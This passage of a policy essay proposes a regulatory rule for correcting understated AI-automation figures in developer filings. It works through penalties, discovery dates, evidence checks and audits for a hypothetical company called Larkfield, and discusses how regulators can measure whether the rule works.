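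A careless developer that waits 30 days past the deadline loses $300,000 in credit, more than the monthly gains of $100,000 or $200,000 that made waiting attractive in earlier examples. The credit stops falling after 40 days, but by then the next filing is usually close, and repeating the wrong figure there adds a second penalty. The rule leaves out a daily charge, which could discourage developers that are already late from correcting their reports.

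The letter is a cruder test than HMRC's, which depends on whether the taxpayer had reason to expect discovery. A developer that hears about a tip-off can still earn credit if it writes before the regulator does. But the date of a letter is much easier to prove than what a developer had reason to expect.

### Limits on the credit

The rule takes away some or all of the credit in these situations:

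- The notice doesn't name the filing. Credit covers only the filings listed.
- The developer destroyed records or knowingly gave a false explanation. It then loses all credit.
- The developer has been late before. A second late correction within three years earns half the credit, and a third earns none. Corrections on time never count towards this limit.
- The low figure saved the developer a measurable amount, such as the price of a safety review it should have paid for. It repays that amount in full, on top of any penalty.

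Individuals who knowingly filed a false figure get no protection. The rule leaves out EPA's exclusion for serious harm, so that developers still have a reason to correct the most harmful understatements.

### What a correction must contain

In the first notice, the developer only has to identify the filing and the figure and say whether the figure is probably too high or too low. The full correction then gives the old and new figures, recalculated figures for earlier quarters, the cause of the error, a list of who knew what and when, and the change that will prevent the same error.

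Earlier quarters need recalculating under both the old and new methods, because a formula error and a new definition can occur together. Suppose Larkfield's formula left out one team and its new rating guide also counts work in which a person approved only the plan:

| Quarter | Figure in the filing | Old method, applied correctly | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8% | 14% | 20% |
| Second | 8% | 14% | 20% |

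Six of the 12 points come from the mistake. The other six come from the new guide and aren't an error. If Larkfield sent only the 8% and 20% figures, the regulator couldn't tell how much of the gap came from each cause, and Larkfield could blame all of it on the guide.

If a figure depends on a survey, the correction should also give the raw answers from before and after any follow-up, and the number of people who didn't answer. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the staff survey in which Anthropic counted a missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic asked 16 staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. Five initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic went back to those five, including one who never gave a direct answer, then reported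 that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it warned that following up only with people whose answers implied more risk could bias the result downwards.

Lawyers will resist the list of who knew more than any other part. The rule requires names but keeps them confidential. Job titles would make companies less nervous, but the regulator would then need a second round of questions to check the discovery date. Corrections should get the same protection that Illinois already gives reports on internal use, which are exempt from its Freedom of Information Act and available only to officials who need to see them.

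The promised change has to be something an inspector can test, such as "the formula now takes its list of teams from payroll" rather than "staff will take more care."

### Checking when the developer knew

Suppose Larkfield sends its notice on September 30 and gives September 20 as the discovery date. The regulator asks for three kinds of record:

- Rating logs, which show when the second team's AI model re-rated the tasks and which guide it used. They show that the run finished on September 2.
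- The history of the internal dashboard, which shows when a new estimate appeared and who opened it. A figure of 19% appeared on September 4, and the reporting officer opened the page on September 6.
- Messages, which show what people made of the numbers. In May, a junior analyst told a colleague that the 8% "seems low".

The discovery date is September 6, so the notice came 24 days later and Larkfield loses ten points of credit, or $100,000. The May message doesn't change this if it was only a hunch. If the analyst had attached 50 re-rated tasks that pointed to 20%, the discovery date would move back to spring.

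Rating logs are the best of the three kinds of evidence, because software writes them automatically. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that AI systems leave extensive logs, which can make their work easier to audit than the same work by people. Messages are the weakest, because people can talk in person instead, delete chats, or copy in a lawyer and claim privilege. Illinois requires developers who redact published documents to keep the unredacted versions for five years, but its Act doesn't require them to keep the records behind a quarterly summary. The rule should require developers to keep rating logs, dashboard histories and internal estimates for five years too.

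The regulator can also re-rate some tasks itself. In a sample of 200 of Larkfield's 1,000 tasks, it should find about 16 automated tasks if the true share is 8% and about 40 if it is 20%, a difference that chance could hardly explain. It could not reliably distinguish 8% from 10% with 200 tasks, however, so it would need a larger sample to detect small errors.

METR's outside review of Anthropic's report took about two months. METR officially began on March 6, 2026, sent the company a draft list of disagreements on March 25 and published on May 8. A regulator working at that pace would finish checking one quarter's figure about a month before the next arrived. METR's agreement also let Anthropic veto publication, which no regulator could accept.

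### Telling a new method from a hidden error

The order of events usually shows why a developer changed its method. If it wrote down the new method and explained why it was better before running it, it was probably trying to measure more accurately. A developer that sees an unwelcome number, tries four other methods and files the lowest result is hiding something, even if it could defend each method on its own. The rating logs would show all five runs. To make the order easier to check, developers should have to file a new method before the quarter in which they first use it.

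A figure can also change with the definition of a term, even if the method stays the same. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose how much of their internal inference runs on "internally deployed models". They use that term for any model that does sensitive work such as AI research, even if customers can use it too, whereas other researchers use it only for models that nobody outside the company can use.

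Suppose 30% of a company's internal inference is research done by unreleased models and another 60% is research done by released ones. The figure is 30% under the narrow definition, which counts only unreleased models, and 90% under the broad one, which counts both. If the company then releases its unreleased models to customers, the narrow figure drops to zero even though the work hasn't changed. A regulator that didn't know the definition might suspect the company of lying and not realize that it needed a different measure.

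The reported average should cover the whole quarter. Charnock and colleagues suggest averaging over the month before publication, which would leave two months of every quarter uncounted. A developer could use its agents heavily in those two months and file a low figure without breaking any rule.

### Comparing filings with public claims

Most public claims are too vague to contradict a filing. Chan, Winter and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that practically all parts of the company use AI assistance, which could be true whether AI led 8% of research tasks or 80%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is more specific. It describes engineering work in which people supply the goal but no longer the method, which sounds close to "high-level supervision". If a developer wrote this about most of its engineering but reported 8% in its filing, the regulator should ask it to explain the difference.

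The most useful explanation starts from the public figure and works down to the filed one. Suppose Larkfield tells customers that AI writes the code in 85% of its coding tasks. Of its 1,000 sampled tasks, 600 involved coding, and AI wrote the code in 510 of those. A person directed each step in 430 of the 510. That leaves 80 tasks that AI led, so the filed figure is 8% of all tasks, assuming people led the other 490. Both figures are then true, and the regulator can test the explanation by drawing 50 of the 430 tasks and checking whether a person really directed them.

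Officials can also compare the filing with records that the company keeps for other reasons. Several of the metrics that Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose leave such records:

| Metric | Records behind it | What would cast doubt on a low automation figure |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of computing | Job logs and hardware reservations, some made months ahead | Research agents use a fast-growing share of computing |
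| Capital share | Budgets and tax accounts | Research computing grows much faster than payroll |
| Headcount | Payroll and staff records | The same number of researchers produce far more work |
| AI permissions | Access settings | Agents can start large training runs without approval |
| Researchers' time | Screen-tracking logs, if the company collects them | Researchers spend most of their day checking agents' work |
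| Staff surveys | Only the answers themselves | Staff say AI does far more than the filing reports |

A developer would find it hard to alter tax accounts or payroll to match one filing, because other people rely on those accounts. But none of these records can prove an understatement. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note, for instance, that headcount may rise while automation spreads, since people become more valuable as long as some essential tasks still need them. Officials can make better use of the records to decide which filings to examine first.

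### Four versions of Larkfield

The table applies the rule to a clerical slip, a changed definition, a correction made just before an audit, and a correction that follows an employee's complaint. The last three each have two outcomes because they depend on details that can be confirmed only from the records.

| Version | Time from discovery to notice | Larkfield pays |
|---|---|---|
| Clerical slip | 10 days | $0 |
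| New definition, with both sets of figures | No error to report | $0 |
| New definition that hides a rise, which the regulator finds | No notice | $3 million |
| Week before an audit, after staff found the error while preparing | 5 days | $200,000 |
| Week before an audit, after 11 weeks of silence | 79 days | $1.35 million |
| After an employee's complaint, with prompt notice | 10 days | $500,000 |
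| After an employee's complaint, with notice in July | 116 days | $3 million |

In the clerical version, somebody typed 8% instead of 20%, and the rating log from before the filing shows 200 automated tasks out of 1,000. The rating team had the right number but no reason to suspect an error until one of them saw the filing. The 14 days start when that person tells the reporting officer. A 12-point error is too large for the quarterly list, so Larkfield sends a full correction, though the explanation may take only a page.

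In the changed-definition case, Larkfield adopts a broader guide and the figure rises from 8% to 20%. It files the new method in advance and recalculates the earlier quarters, so it has nothing to correct. A switch to a narrower guide is more worrying. Suppose the old guide gives 20% for the third quarter, an executive sees that number on October 2, and three days later Larkfield switches to a narrower guide that gives 9% and files only that figure. Every task rating might be defensible under the new guide, but the method on file is still the old one, which gives 20%, and the dates suggest that somebody chose the new guide for its result.

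Many corrections will arrive just before audits, for innocent reasons. The law firm Cooley advises developers to start preparing well before the Illinois audits begin in 2028, and warns that an audit report could become a roadmap for regulators. Companies that take this advice will review old filings and find mistakes. If Larkfield's staff discover on November 25 that they overlooked readable logs, and the company sends notice on November 30, it gets the full credit for a careless error.

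In the worse version, the reporting officer had the result on September 12, according to the rating log. The credit has fallen to its lowest level, so the original error costs $600,000. Larkfield also repeated the 8% in its October filing, which adds $750,000 for a deliberate error. It still does better to come forward and pay the $1.35 million, because silence would cost $3 million on average if the audit had a 50% chance of exposing both errors.

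Whether an audit has close to a 50% chance depends on what the auditor checks. The Illinois audit covers the ban on false statements, and auditors can see all the materials they reasonably need, although the developer may stop them from copying anything or taking notes. The yearly audit in the U.S. House bill covers only whether a developer follows its own safety framework, so an auditor could complete it without looking at an automation figure.

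In the complaint version, the junior analyst tells managers on April 1 about the executive's lower estimate, and the managers tell the reporting officer on April 5. The analyst goes to the regulator on April 10, and the regulator's letter arrives on April 12. Larkfield's notice on April 15 still earns the 50% credit because its 14 days have not run out. The analyst knew only some of the facts, which answers the objection that the regulator already knew. If Larkfield waited until July 30, the last day the Justice Department's policy could allow, it would owe the full $3 million.

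This version also depends on the analyst being willing to speak up. The Illinois Act requires an anonymous channel for complaints, but only for employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Somebody who rates research tasks may not be covered. The Act also requires that officers and directors see the complaints only once a quarter. A rule with a 14-day deadline should open the channel to everyone who works on the figure and send complaints to the reporting officer at once, unless the complaint is about that officer.

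### Measuring whether the rule works

The regulator should publish both the average time from discovery to correction and the average time from the original filing to correction. The first relies on a discovery date that the developer supplies, so it may fall only because companies have learned to record discoveries later. It also leaves out errors that companies never report. The second uses dates that nobody can dispute, but it gets worse when a developer finds a two-year-old error, even if the developer reports it the next day.

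The share of corrections that are unprompted can rise while the rule is failing. Suppose developers send eight corrections on their own and eight more after letters from the regulator, so the unprompted share is 50%. If the regulator then halves its letters to save money, and prompted corrections fall to four, the share rises to 67% even though the government learns about four fewer errors.

A count of corrections is just as ambiguous, since it rises when companies become more honest or more careless. The direction of the corrections is a little more informative. If nine in ten raise the reported figure, first filings probably tend to understate it. But better logs also tend to reveal AI work that people had taken credit for, so the pattern doesn't prove that anyone understated the figure on purpose.

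The share of early notices that lead to no change is also worth tracking. If almost no notices lead to a change, lawyers are probably reporting every doubt. If every notice does, companies may be waiting until they are certain, which defeats the purpose of an early warning.

The best measure is the share of errors that developers report themselves, estimated through random checks. The regulator picks filings at random some months after they arrive, re-rates the tasks without looking at any correction, and counts how many of the errors it finds had already been reported by the developer. This is the only measure here that covers errors developers kept quiet about, though it misses those that re-rating can't detect. The estimate will be imprecise if there are few developers. Ten developers would make 40 filings a year, and checking half of them might turn up five errors. If developers had already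 reported three of the five, the best estimate of the share would be 60%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. The regulator would need several years of checks to tell whether the rule had changed anything.
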